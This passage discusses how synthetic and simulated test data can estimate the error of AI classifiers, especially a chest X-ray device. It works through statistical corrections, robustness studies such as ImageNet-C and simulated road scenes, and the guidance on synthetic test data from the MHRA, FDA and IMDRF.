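| | Wrong on the synthetic image | Right on the synthetic image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the real image | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Right on the real image | 8 | 332 | 340 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

In the pairs, the error is 60 / 400 = 15% on real images and 48 / 400 = 12% on synthetic images. The synthetic images therefore understate the error by 3 percentage points, and the corrected error is 12% + 3% = 15%.

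The 400 real images alone also give an error of 15%. The correction doesn't change the estimate here because the synthetic error is 12% in both the pairs and the large set. If the synthetic error had been 11% in the large set, this would suggest that the 400 patients were slightly harder than average, and the corrected error would be 14%.

The benefit is a smaller margin of error. Each pair contributes a difference of 1 if the classifier fails only on the real image, −1 if it fails only on the synthetic one, and 0 otherwise. The average squared difference is 28 / 400 = 0.07, so the variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691. The variance for the large set is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The 95% margin is

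1.96 × √(0.0691 / 400 + 0.1056 / 10,000) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 points. With the 400 real images alone, it would be 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 3.5 points. To reach 2.7 points without synthetic data, the manufacturer would need about 700 real cases.

Even an unlimited number of synthetic images would reduce the margin only to about 2.6 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

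The improvement depends on the classifier failing on the same patients in both versions. Suppose it still failed on 60 real images and 48 synthetic ones, but only 7 patients were in both groups. It would then have failed on the real image alone for 53 patients and on the synthetic image alone for 41, and the margin would grow to 4.8 points. The manufacturer would have done better to ignore the synthetic data, so a synthetic test set can have the right overall error rate and still be useless for this purpose.

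Boyeau and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the synthetic results, in both the large set and the pairs, by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0, the synthetic data has no effect. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.75, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points. In the example with only 7 shared failures, the best weight is practically zero, and the margin returns to 3.5 points. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts how much it relies on synthetic data as results come in, and falls back on real data if the synthetic results prove inaccurate.

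### What the correction assumes

The diagnoses of the 400 real cases have to be correct. If eight were wrong, the error measured on them could be off by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, and the margin of error wouldn't account for this. Wrong labels in the synthetic data do less harm if they are equally common in the pairs and in the large set, because the correction then removes their effect on average. The correction would fail if radiologists checked the labels of the 400 paired synthetic images but not those of the other 10,000.

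The pairs also have to be representative. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on testing robots, draws all its test scenes from one pool and randomly picks which ones to also run in the real world. A hospital can't do this as easily, because patients who have both a standing and a bedside X-ray on the same day may be getting worse quickly, and patients in intensive care may have no standing X-ray at all.

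Suppose the error rate on synthetic images is 3 points too low for the kind of patient in the pairs, but 9 points too low for intensive-care patients, who make up half of the people the device is for. The average gap would be 6 points, so the true error would be 12% + 6% = 18%. The corrected result would still be 15%, plus or minus 2.7 points, and the interval would miss the true value. Adding more pairs of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

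Even with representative pairs, the result is an average across all patients. If 40 of the 400 patients were in intensive care and the classifier failed on 30% of them, the margin of error for that group would be about 14 percentage points from the real cases alone. A manufacturer making a claim about intensive care needs enough pairs from intensive care patients. It should also use only one pair per patient, or adjust the calculation, because several images of the same person provide less information than the same number of images of different people.

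Finally, the generator should be independent of the classifier's training data. If both were trained on the same X-rays, the synthetic cases may resemble the classifier's training examples, and the synthetic error may be too low. Pairs from new patients would reveal this, and the correction would account for it. But if the 400 patients were in the training data, the classifier would probably do unusually well on their real images too, and the corrected error would be too low.

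The correction also applies only to the classifier and the change that the manufacturer tested. After a software update, the manufacturer can run the new version on the same pairs without collecting more data. But if the manufacturer keeps choosing the version that does best on those pairs, the results on them will gradually overstate how well the chosen version performs, as with any reused test set.

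### Estimating the error without pairs

Often there are a few labelled real cases but no synthetic counterparts for them. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, offer a theory for this situation. They divide all possible cases into regions, each centred on one real case, and compare the classifier's performance on the real and synthetic cases in the same region. With a probability that the user chooses,

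real error ≥ (√(E − ε − B + D) − √D)²

Here E is the error on the synthetic cases, and ε is the average difference between the classifier's results on real and synthetic cases in the same region. B allows for the small number of real cases, and D shrinks towards zero as the number of synthetic cases grows. If E is 20%, ε is 5%, B is 4% and D is negligible, the real error is at least 11%.

Like the correction with pairs, this bound depends on how one classifier behaves, so it can be useful even when the synthetic data are easy to recognise as synthetic. The OSYN method generates many synthetic cases and selects those that maximise the bound.

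However, the proof suggests that the synthetic cases mainly supply an estimate of how common each kind of case is. E − ε can't exceed the error on the real cases, weighted by how many synthetic cases fall into each region. The synthetic cases therefore can't reveal a failure in a region where the classifier was right about the real case. The theorem also assumes that the synthetic cases are spread over the regions in the same proportions as real ones. Hoang Thanh and colleagues have to take those proportions from the generator itself, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the generator reproduces them.

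The tests of OSYN used eight classifiers on each of three tables of data about bank customers and incomes. In all 24 tests, OSYN's bound was below the true error, as it should be, by at most 4.5 percentage points. For one classifier that predicted whether bank customers would accept an offer, the true error was 11.7% and the bound was 11.5%. The plain synthetic error was 21.4%, and a standard method that resampled the 500 real test cases gave 35.0%.

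The resampling method was unlikely to do well because the researchers had deliberately chosen an unrepresentative test set. Only 11.7% of the bank's customers had accepted the offer, but those who accepted made up 40% of the test cases. Reweighting the two groups to their known shares of the bank's customers might have removed much of the error and would have been a fairer comparison.

The generator also had the advantage of having learned from the same data that the researchers used to calculate the true error. A manufacturer with that much labelled data wouldn't need synthetic cases. When the researchers trained the generator on a much smaller dataset, the plain synthetic error for a neural network rose to 46.5%, although the true error was 10.5%. OSYN's lower bound of 8.3% was still valid, but looser than the 9.5% it had reached with the better generator.

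OSYN's biggest drawback for medical devices is that it calculates only a lower bound on a classifier's error. This can show that a classifier is too inaccurate to use, but a manufacturer has to show that the error is below some limit, which requires an upper bound. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no upper bound they can calculate, and that they haven't yet tested the method on images.

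## Studies that compare synthetic test results with real ones

Researchers have run the same models on synthetic and real test data and compared the scores, mostly for photographs and road scenes. A synthetic test can be right in one respect and wrong in another. It may give the correct error rate, put several models in the correct order, or show correctly whether errors become more common as a condition gets worse. Here are invented error rates for two X-ray classifiers:

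| | A, clear images | A, grainy images | B, clear images | B, grainy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test | 10% | 16% | 12% | 24% |
| Synthetic test | 5% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

All four synthetic error rates are wrong, but the test correctly ranks A above B and shows that grain makes both worse. A manufacturer could use it to choose between the classifiers, though not to state how many pneumonias either one misses.

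### Altered photographs and new photographs

The best-known synthetic robustness test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tests 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to see whether models that withstand such corruptions also cope with shifts in unedited photographs. The real shifts include ImageNetV2, a second test set built to reproduce the original, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

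A simple comparison would be misleading, because a more accurate model tends to do better on every test. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Taori and his co-authors therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the score on ordinary images

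In the paper's example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with the same starting accuracies would reach 70% and 80% on those images, then ρ, the difference between actual and expected accuracy, is 5 points for the first model and −4 for the second, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

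After this correction, robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated weakly with average robustness to the corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05). Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, better predicted performance on new datasets, but models trained on those corruptions gained little on them. Adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames, which people see as nearly identical. However, those based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than ordinary versions.

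Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry and compared them with the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C. These are error rates for versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Ordinary images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
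| More training images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

AugMix combines simple edits of the training images, and DeepAugment distorts the images with a second network. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the networks were not trained on the corruptions they were tested on.

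The models rank in nearly the same order on synthetic and real blur. The three versions that score between 54% and 55% on real blur are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The combined method does best on both tests, although it is slightly worse than ordinary training on ordinary images. Its advantage therefore can't come from higher general accuracy, which was Taori's main objection to such comparisons.

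Synthetic tests are much less reliable for predicting the size of the improvement. The combined method reduces the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur, almost a threefold difference.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and his co-authors present their results as contradicting an earlier version of Taori's paper, but most of the findings are compatible. They compared artificial blur with real blur, so the synthetic test imitated the change it was meant to predict. Taori and his co-authors averaged results over many corruptions and compared the average with results on a new collection of photographs, which differs from the old one in ways nobody has fully described. They say a specific corruption might still predict a specific real shift.

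ImageNetV2 may also be poorly suited to this comparison. Models lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the loss is only 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the set was built. If much of the drop comes from how the images were selected, that could explain why results on noisy or blurred images don't predict it.

The two teams largely agree on ImageNet-R, which both examined. It contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other depictions of ImageNet objects. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced ResNet-50's error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same method.

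Hendrycks and his co-authors also found a shift where these methods gave little or no help. They trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. On French shopfronts, the error of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered it only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops have different architecture and signs, which image edits like these do not imitate.

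For the X-ray classifier, adding noise could be a reasonable test of how it handles a machine that produces grainier images, provided that the added noise resembles the machine's. It would be a very poor test of how the classifier performs at a hospital whose patients have different diseases. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports choosing corruptions carefully, because some selections predicted natural robustness much better than other selections and better than existing benchmarks.

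### Real snow, fog and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares synthetic and real test results for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at medium severity. They compared the scores with those on ACDC, which contains real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

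| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The last column converts each correlation r into a more practical figure, ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The formula holds if the models' scores on the two tests follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. Guessing would give 50%, and Taori's correlation of 0.24 gives 58%.

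Artificial snow ranked the models best, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person. Artificial frost predicted results on real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name and appearance are poor reasons to trust it. The result for night was weak partly because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather to compare models. Someone who used the fog test to choose between two models for foggy roads would pick the worse one about four times in ten. Agnihotri and colleagues also correlated raw scores without removing the effect of general accuracy, so some of the 0.759 correlation may reflect only that good models do well on both tests.

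### Corruption tests for newer models

ImageNet-C is a less useful test of models trained on billions of web images, because some of those images already contain blur and compression artefacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that a model may therefore score well only because it saw similar images in training. They designed six new distortions that should be unfamiliar even to these models. The distortions were difficult for models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, though the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

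The new distortions rarely appear in web images, so they can test whether a model copes with something new. But few cameras probably produce them, so a model's error rate on them may have little to do with its errors in use. The original problem, testing a model on distortions it saw in training, arises in a simpler form with medical devices. If device makers add artificial noise to the training X-rays and then test with the same noise, they mostly measure how well the classifier learned that noise.

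Averages over several levels of severity can also hide which model is better at a given level. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes images gradually, reports that the ranking of models can depend on the strength of the change, and confirms this for seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. Suppose classifier A loses 2 points of accuracy when contrast drops slightly and 40 when it drops severely, while B loses 8 and 20. B has the smaller average loss, 14 points against 21, but A is the better choice for a hospital whose images have only slightly reduced contrast.

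*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for models that combine images and text, points out that corruption benchmarks often assume a stronger distortion makes the task harder. This assumption needs checking. The paper also finds that robustness does not simply depend on the number of weights a model has.

*CNS-Bench* offers some indirect evidence that generated shifts have something in common with real ones. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts of synthetic and ImageNet images did better on a real shifted dataset, without a significant loss on ImageNet. But synthetic images that are useful for training can still give the wrong error rate when used as a test.

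### Generated cases for small groups and other populations

A developer often has enough test data to estimate a model's overall error rate but too little to estimate it for a subgroup. If a model makes four errors on 20 patients over 90, its estimated error rate for that group is 20%, plus or minus about 18 points. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues train a generator on the available test data and use it to produce many more cases from the small group. Their method, 3S, can also generate a population that differs from the original in a specified way, such as being ten years older on average.

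Generating extra cases can help because the generator learns from the whole test set. If blood pressure and age are related similarly at 85 and at 95, the patients aged 85 provide information about the older ones. The generated cases remove most of the random error that comes from having only 20 people. But the developer has to assume that the generator has learned the right relationships for people over 90, and generating many cases doesn't test that assumption.

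To estimate the remaining uncertainty, van Breugel and his co-authors train several generators and compare their results. If five generators give error rates of 14%, 17%, 18%, 21% and 25%, the developer knows that the answer depends considerably on the generator. Close agreement is less informative, because all five learned from the same 20 people and could share the same mistake. The researchers report that their intervals reliably contained the model's true performance, even when the generator had learned from the test set it was supposed to extend.

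For shifted populations, they claim only that the results can show how performance changes from one scenario to another, even where the absolute estimates are inaccurate. This is useful for deciding where to collect real data. A maker that expects older patients could generate synthetic data with three age distributions, see where the classifier's error rises fastest, and recruit patients of that age.

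Testing on generated cases is riskier for a developer who has no real data. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) considers a developer who trains and tests a model on data from a single generator. The error estimate is biased because the model has learned the generator's peculiarities along with the task. The estimate also varies a lot between generators. Testing on data from other, separately trained generators reduces both problems but doesn't replace a real test set.

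If a manufacturer has many real cases and lacks only the diagnoses, it may not need a generator. Hoang Thanh and colleagues mention active testing, which selects the cases most worth labelling and still gives an unbiased estimate of the error. For X-rays already in a hospital's archive, paying radiologists to read a few hundred well-chosen ones would avoid the question of whether synthetic images are realistic.

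### Simulated mammograms

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built M-SYNTH, a set of simulated breast X-rays for testing AI. As Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography AI*, they made the images in three steps:

1. Generate random digital models of breasts with four distributions of glandular tissue.
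2. Insert a mass into some of them.
3. Simulate the paths of X-rays through each model to a digital copy of the imaging machine.

The researchers also varied the radiation dose and the density of the mass. They always know the correct label because they decide whether there is a mass.

Synthetic data gives researchers control that real patients can't provide. A clinic could hardly justify X-raying the same woman at several doses just to test software, and it can't make a tumour denser while keeping the rest of the breast the same.

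The AI model did worse in denser breasts and better with denser masses. Sizikova and colleagues say they expected both results, which makes sense because dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. But matching expectations is only a modest test of a simulator. If performance fell by 5 points in one simulator and by 25 in another, both would show the expected direction. A manufacturer would need real mammograms sorted by breast density to tell which simulator was more accurate. These are much easier to obtain than repeated exposures, so the manufacturer could check the effect of density on real images and then use the simulator with more confidence for the effect of dose.

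*T-SYNTH* (2025) has since added another knowledge-based set of synthetic breast images. Researchers can also edit real medical images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of synthetic data, describes RadEdit, which uses a diffusion model to make controlled changes to biomedical images to find out where the model being tested fails. As with other altered images, somebody has to check that the original diagnosis still applies.

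Simulation and editing don't cover changes that their designers didn't think of. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention classifiers for diabetic eye disease that developers tuned in the laboratory but that performed worse in clinics in Thailand. Tests on simulated eye images would have revealed this drop only if the simulation had included whatever was different about the clinics' images.

### Simulated roads

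The most detailed comparison comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) ran a small and a large version of YOLOv8, a program that draws boxes around vehicles, on real and simulated road scenes. They scored both versions by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counted as correct if it named the right kind of vehicle and its box overlapped enough with the labelled one.

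The first dataset was KITTI, which contains camera recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe. An existing simulation, Virtual KITTI 2, recreates five of these recordings frame by frame, for a total of 2,116 frames.

| Scene | Small, real | Small, simulated | Large, real | Large, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
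| Mostly stationary camera | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The simulation correctly identified the easiest and hardest scenes for both detectors, but it ranked the scene with the stationary camera second instead of fourth. In frame-by-frame tests, real and simulated scores differed significantly in eight of the ten comparisons. The simulated scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so adding a fixed amount wouldn't correct them.

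Some of the gap comes from the labels. People labelled the real images and missed many partly hidden cars, so when the detector found those cars, it counted as a false alarm. A program labelled the simulated images and included cars that a person could barely see, so when the detector overlooked them, it counted as a miss. In the crowded urban scene, the large detector had 3,028 false alarms and 345 misses on the real images, but 913 false alarms and 1,681 misses on the simulated ones. A manufacturer comparing real and simulated X-rays could easily have the same problem if radiologists label the real images and the simulator labels its own.

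For the second dataset, Fokkinga and her co-authors rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven in a game engine. They labelled 60 real frames from each of four videos and generated 1,000 simulated frames to match each video.

| Condition | Small, real | Small, simulated | Large, real | Large, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Rainy day | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
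| Dry night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Rainy night | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The small detector's score fell by 0.14 on the real images and 0.17 on the simulated ones when conditions changed from a dry day to a rainy night. The large detector's score fell by 0.18 on the real images and 0.14 on the simulated ones. A developer who tested only these two conditions would think the simulation was quite accurate.

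The intermediate conditions show that the simulation gets the cause of the drop wrong. Darkness alone lowered the detectors' scores by only 0.03 in reality but by 0.17 to 0.19 in the simulation. Adding rain at night then lowered them by another 0.11 to 0.15 in reality but raised both slightly in the simulation. A developer relying on the simulation would therefore have worked on darkness and ignored rain. The real figures are uncertain too, because 60 frames from one 15-minute video show similar traffic, and the videos differed in more than weather and light.

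Fokkinga and colleagues also describe SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset with 2.5 million labelled frames. Its developers compared it with BDD100K, a large collection of real images. Performance fell in similar ways on both as the weather and time of day changed. However, detectors did best under overcast skies in the real images and in clear weather in the simulated ones. The two collections show different places, so the comparison can't separate the effects of simulation and location.

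A gap between simulation and reality is hard to judge without knowing how much real recordings differ from one another. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) proposes using that difference as a baseline for a program that detects traffic cones. It compares real images with other real images before comparing them with simulated ones. If AP typically differs by 0.05 between two real recordings made under the same conditions, a simulated score that is 0.05 too low is not a concern, but the 0.28 gap for the small detector on a dry night would be.

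All of these road comparisons score a detector on individual images, so they don't measure how driving mistakes build on each other. If a car steers slightly wrong, its camera records a different scene in the next moment, which may lead to a larger mistake. To find out whether a simulator reproduces this, developers have to run the same driving system in the simulator and on a physical vehicle. Mistakes don't build up this way in a device that only reads finished X-rays, so the detector studies are a closer parallel for it than road tests would be.

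### Which results carry over

The evidence is strongest that synthetic tests can rank models, provided that the synthetic change closely imitates the real one. Some of the studies tested many models, and the results for blur and snow agree. In the TNO study, the large detector scored higher than the small one in all nine settings, on both simulated and real images, but that was an easy comparison. Manufacturers usually have to choose between two similar versions of one product. The correlations above come from models that differ much more, so they probably overstate how often a synthetic test would identify the better version.

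There is moderate evidence that synthetic tests can predict the direction in which performance changes. Simulated mammograms and SHIFT mostly gave plausible trends, and Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that simulations can reproduce many of the trends seen in real tests. That conclusion is based partly on the TNO study, which shares authors with the review, and simulated trends can be wrong, as with the reversed effect of rain at night. A manufacturer can check a large effect with relatively few real cases. If the error rises from 10% to 20% when a condition worsens, 200 real cases under each condition give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on the difference, which is enough to confirm the direction.

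There is only weak evidence that synthetic tests give accurate absolute error rates. Van Breugel and his co-authors obtained good estimates when they trained the generator on real test cases of the same kind. In the road scenes, the gap in AP ranged from zero to 0.28 depending on the scene and the detector, and the simulated scores alone did not show how large it would be. A manufacturer that wants to report an error rate from simulated images therefore needs paired real cases to measure the gap for its own model.

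Hofmeijer and her co-authors note that researchers have studied synthetic data much less for testing object detectors than for training them. The published successes that a supplier cites may therefore concern training, which has different requirements. Training on varied simulated scenes can improve a detector even if the scenes are unrealistic, and according to the review, variety often helps more than visual realism. Test scenes must also be accurate, because an unrealistic scene can cause errors that would never occur in use or fail to reveal ones that would.

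## What regulators and standards ask of synthetic test data

A manufacturer that has measured the gap between its synthetic and real test results still has to persuade an assessor to accept the synthetic results as evidence. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) give detailed advice on this in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)*. They wrote it with an expert group convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank linked to the University of Cambridge.

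The advice isn't official MHRA guidance. It mainly covers tables of patient data used for risk prediction or clinical decision support. It doesn't cover synthetic images, although the group thinks some of the principles may inform later guidance on them. The maker of the chest X-ray classifier can therefore apply it only by analogy.

This advice hardly fits optimised inputs. Reich and colleagues use the FDA's definition, under which synthetic data generally imitate the structure, properties and relationships of real patient data. An image from activation maximisation does not imitate real patient data, so a manufacturer that followed all of this advice would still have to answer the notified bodies' item 11 separately.

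### Fidelity, representativeness and transparency

The group expects regulators to look for fidelity, representativeness and transparency. Transparency means that the manufacturer explains how it generated the data, what it assumed and why it used synthetic data. This explanation might reveal that the generator left out all intensive care patients, but the data would still lack them.

Fidelity often conflicts with privacy. If a data holder removes every combination of age, sex and diagnosis that fewer than ten patients share, this protects those patients but also removes the rare cases most needed to test robustness. Reich and colleagues recommend prioritising fidelity and protecting privacy in other ways, such as letting only authorised users see the data.

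Most of the document consists of questions for the manufacturer. Some concern the source data, such as whether anyone modified them before using them to train the generator. Others concern the generator's assumptions and settings, whether anyone has validated it before, and whether it might amplify existing biases. The manufacturer should also compare synthetic and real data one variable at a time and check the relationships between variables.

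The group sets no pass marks and doesn't require particular measures, so a manufacturer could report both comparisons honestly and still have a poor test set, as in the earlier example of the clinic with three drugs.

### How much of the evidence can be synthetic

Reich and colleagues ask manufacturers to state how heavily they rely on synthetic data. They distinguish four levels of reliance. The examples here apply those levels to the X-ray classifier.

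| Level | Role of the synthetic data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They supplement a large real dataset | 500 synthetic bedside X-rays alongside 10,000 real X-rays |
| 2 | They fill gaps, together with expert knowledge or a model of the underlying process | Noise calculated from the physics of the X-ray machine |
| 3 | They interpolate or extend limited real data | 2,000 images generated from 50 real ones |
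| 4 | They are the main evidence, without further real data or expert adjustment | A test set that consists only of generated images |

The group says that, in most cases, evidence for regulators should not be purely synthetic. A manufacturer that wants an exception needs a very strong justification and must explain the limitations in its submission. In its glossary, the group calls unseen real data the gold standard for validation before a product goes on sale, but accepts that synthetic test sets may be appropriate if the manufacturer can justify them.

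The levels are useful for describing a submission, but less useful for judging whether it is good enough. The group doesn't match them to device classes, beyond saying that reliance on synthetic data should generally fall as risk rises. The order of the middle levels is also debatable, since level 2 could involve a poor, untested physical model and level 3 a modest interpolation between well-studied patients.

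Reich and colleagues accept testing edge cases as one use of synthetic data. Edge cases are rare, unusual or extreme situations that matter for robustness but that real datasets may not represent well. Synthetic cases can help estimate how a device performs in them. However, a manufacturer generates such cases because it has few real ones, so it also has little to check them against. The group recommends relying on synthetic data least for high-risk devices, which may need these tests most.

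The group mainly responds by asking for more justification. Validating the generator beforehand is especially important when it produces edge cases or data for under-represented groups. A manufacturer that extends its real data with synthetic cases should check those cases against whatever real data are available, have experts review them, and state where acceptable extrapolation ends and unsafe generalisation begins. For the X-ray classifier, a manufacturer with real images at full dose and half dose could reasonably interpolate to three quarters. Extrapolating to a tenth would be much harder to defend, because sources of noise that hardly matter at normal doses may dominate at that level.

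One of the group's questions is how a highly explainable model reduces uncertainty and supports a lower requirement for clinical validation. This could encourage manufacturers to put too much weight on explanations. The reasoning makes sense for a short scoring rule that a doctor can check line by line. But a manufacturer might offer a set of optimised images as proof that its neural network is explainable, and then ask for less testing on real patients. The forced-choice experiments give little support for reducing testing on that basis.

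### Independent data and follow-up after launch

Reich and colleagues ask whether a synthetic dataset is independent enough of the training data, given its source and how it was generated. Manufacturers should also have safeguards against reusing synthetic data across training, tuning and testing.

Suppose a manufacturer trains its classifier on 20,000 X-rays from one hospital, trains a generator on the same images, and tests the classifier on the generator's output. None of the test images appeared in training, so a search for duplicates would find nothing. Yet if the hospital's lettering appears on every pneumonia image, the generator will probably reproduce it, and a classifier that relies on the lettering will score well. Training the generator on data from another hospital would be a better safeguard than generating more images.

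The group also warns of model collapse, in which models get worse over several rounds of training on the output of earlier models. This is mainly a danger for training, but it could also affect testing if a manufacturer kept retraining an image generator on its own output, because rare cases could gradually disappear from the test set.

Regulators may accept gaps in the evidence when a product goes on sale if the manufacturer plans to close them later, for example where synthetic data stood in for missing groups of patients. Reich and colleagues encourage manufacturers to collect data on real performance over the five years until recertification, and to consider extra measures where they relied on synthetic data. A manufacturer that used synthetic bedside X-rays could compare the classifier's results with confirmed diagnoses at the first few hospitals that use it on bedside machines. The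 manufacturer would learn about a failure only after the classifier had missed diagnoses in some patients, so follow-up is a poor substitute for testing before sale when an error could be fatal.

### What the FDA and other regulators add

The FDA's main text on this subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, according to the agency's web page. The draft, published in January 2025, makes non-binding recommendations on what to include when applying to market a device. The FDA had put the final version on its B-list, which the trade publication MedTech Dive describes as documents the agency could finalise depending on resources. In April 2026, the publication reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, still planned to issue the final version.

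The draft's direct request about synthetic data is short. The FDA wants a comprehensive explanation of how the manufacturer generated them and why they are fit for purpose. Its recommendations for test data in general are more demanding:

- Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the developers should have no access to them during development.
- At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.
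- The manufacturer should describe how well the data represent patients, diseases, equipment and conditions, including imaging protocols and settings such as intensive care.
- Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval, and the manufacturer should generally report results by patient group, site and equipment.

A generator can't easily supply data that represents a new site. If it learned from hospital A's data, labelling its output "hospital B" and "hospital C" doesn't make the evidence more independent. The FDA also warns that an irrelevant cue, such as a ruler in pictures of melanoma, is particularly hard to discover if it appears in both the development and validation data.

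The FDA also recommends that developers process test data only in ways that represent the real data the device will meet and are consistent with the processing built into the final device. Adding noise to an X-ray could satisfy this if real low-dose images contain the same kind of noise, but smoothing the noisy images before the test wouldn't, unless the final device also smooths its images.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from several countries coordinate their approaches, is more openly sceptical. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, a draft dated 7 April 2026, states that it is neither regulation nor guidance. The draft distinguishes altering existing data from generating synthetic data. It gives controlled rotations and brightness changes of X-rays as examples of alterations that can preserve the clinically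 relevant features. Synthetic or simulated data may help with privacy and with rare diseases.

Both kinds may fail to reflect the complexity of real data, and the IMDRF working group is particularly unsure whether synthetic data can adequately replace human data in validation. Whether a manufacturer may use either kind at all depends on the jurisdiction. The group recommends documenting how the data were made and used, justifying that they suit the purpose, and tagging them when they are generated. Tagging takes little effort, and without it someone might later make the serious mistake of merging 5,000 generated X-rays with 1,000 real ones and reporting a result on "6,000 patients".

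For robustness, the IMDRF draft recommends stress tests and sensitivity analysis, which show how noise, outliers, adversarial attacks and other input variations affect a model. It also suggests red teaming, in which a team deliberately looks for weaknesses. Manufacturers can then tell users the limits within which the device works. Altered and generated images are well suited to finding these limits. If the classifier's detection rate falls sharply once the dose drops below 40% of normal, the manufacturer has a reason to test real images around that level and may have to exclude lower doses from the intended use.

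### Judging whether a simulation is credible

The FDA has gone further with physics-based simulations. Its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), applies to physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in a January 2024 agency webinar that the guidance does not cover stand-alone machine-learning models. For hybrid models, it covers only the first-principles parts.

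For synthetic X-rays, the guidance therefore seems to cover a program that calculates the noise caused by a lower radiation dose, but not a diffusion model trained on examples to generate low-dose images, even though the diffusion model's errors may be harder to understand. A manufacturer using a diffusion model could still follow the same procedure voluntarily.

The procedure has nine steps. The right-hand column applies them to a program that adds low-dose noise to real chest X-rays.

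| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Does the classifier miss more pneumonias if the hospital halves the dose? |
| 2. State the context of use | Simulated half-dose images supplement a smaller set of real ones |
| 3. Assess the model risk | Medium, for the reasons given below |
| 4. Choose the kinds of evidence | Software checks, measurements on a test object and comparison with real images |
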